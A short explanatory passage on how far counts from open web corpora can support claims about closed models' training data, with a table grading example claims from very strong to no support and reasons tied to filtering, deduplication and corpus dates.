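Whether an open count is good enough depends on the claim it has to support.

| Claim about a closed model's data | Support from an open count |
|---|---|
| It includes reviews and plot summaries of Terminator films | Very strong |
| A few per cent of the text mentions AI, rather than 0.01% or half | Fairly strong |
| Far more of its web pages from 2024 than from 2021 mention chatbots | Fairly strong |
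| Most depictions of AI in it are hostile | Weak |
| Exactly 2.97% of it is about AI | None |
| It does not include a particular story | None |

The claim about film reviews is safe because any one of many pages would make it true. If an open corpus has thousands of pages that retell Skynet's revolt, a company would need a deliberate and very thorough filter to exclude them all. This reasoning does not apply to a single obscure blog post, which a company could lose by chance when it samples or deduplicates its data.

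Comparisons between types of web document are safer than totals if filters remove the same share of each type. A filter that removes half of the blog posts on every topic leaves the ratio of posts about chatbots to posts about gardening unchanged. The claim about hostile depictions is weaker because violence filters, purchased novels and synthetic stories about well-behaved AIs could affect hostile and friendly portrayals differently.

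Open corpora are least reliable as stand-ins for undisclosed training data when a document or phrase is missing from them. The Pile contains no occurrence of "as an AI language model", but its text ends in 2020, and a corpus that runs to 2026 must contain many. A story missing from every open corpus may still be in undisclosed training data through a scanned book, a licensed archive or a conversation in which a user pasted the whole text.
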